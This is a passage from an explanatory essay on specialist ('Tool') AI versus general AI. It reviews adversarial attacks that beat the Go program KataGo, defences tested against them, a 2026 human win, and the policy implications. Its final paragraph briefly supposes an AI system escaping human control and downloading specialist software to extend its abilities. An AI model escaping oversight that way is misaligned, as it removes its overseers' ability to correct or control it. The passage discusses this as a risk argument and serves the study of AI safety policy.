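Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In the second, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer. The team trained new attackers against each defended program:

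| Defended program | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first attacker in the table used a new strategy. The other three used variations on the original one that look similar to people and are no harder for people to defend against. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about positions that neither side would choose to create.

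The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker trained against the nine-round program won 81 per cent of games when the program ran 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent when it ran 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) presents a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and greatly reduces the original attacker's average success rate from about 70 per cent. That is encouraging, but learning to resist known attacks is easier than finding them, which took 18 times as much computing in the nine-round experiment. KataGo has continued training since 2024, so these win rates may not apply to the current version.

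A human victory over KataGo in July 2026 had a different explanation. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match and won the next two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. In the second game, he used the opening to limit KataGo's chances of a comeback and then protected his lead. The match suggests that the best human still needs a sizeable advantage to beat KataGo by playing well.

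These results matter for Tool AI because Aguirre wants autonomous tools to come with a guarantee that states the probability of failure and gives a reason to believe it. An estimate based on KataGo's record against professionals would have been reassuringly low, but badly misleading for anyone relying on KataGo against an opponent who knew its weakness. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs can eventually provide such guarantees. Proving that an operator can always switch a program off seems achievable, but proving that KataGo never misjudges a group of stones would be far harder.

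General models also fail when people search for inputs that defeat them, so this weakness is not a reason to prefer them over specialists. Wang and colleagues add that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The danger is also smaller where nobody gains from a failure, as in protein-structure prediction, than in share trading or fraud detection, where a system has many opponents.

### Which policies the evidence supports

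A specialist can be enough for a well-defined task with a reliable measure of success, and a buyer should have a good reason to choose a general agent instead. For example, a fusion machine's controller doesn't need to read its operators' email, and without that ability it has fewer ways to cause harm. If other people might benefit from a specialist's failure, its developers should test it against opponents trained to make it fail, because ordinary tests missed a weakness in the Go program KataGo for years.

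A cap on computing power aimed at the largest general models could leave many specialist scientific systems unaffected. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, though some specialist systems need far more than AlphaFold did.

The evidence does not show that specialist systems can replace general AI across the economy. In chess, Go and plasma control, people had already separated the task from everything around it. Most jobs mix many small tasks, and part of the skill is noticing which one needs doing next. A ban on general AI might still be right if the risks are great enough, but its supporters should expect to give up substantial benefits, at least for a while.

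A specialist lead does not make general AI less dangerous. Today's general models would lose to the chess engine Stockfish almost every time, yet they can write software, control robots and prove theorems. A system that escaped human control would have little need to win at chess, and it could download specialist software such as Stockfish for tasks it couldn't do well itself.
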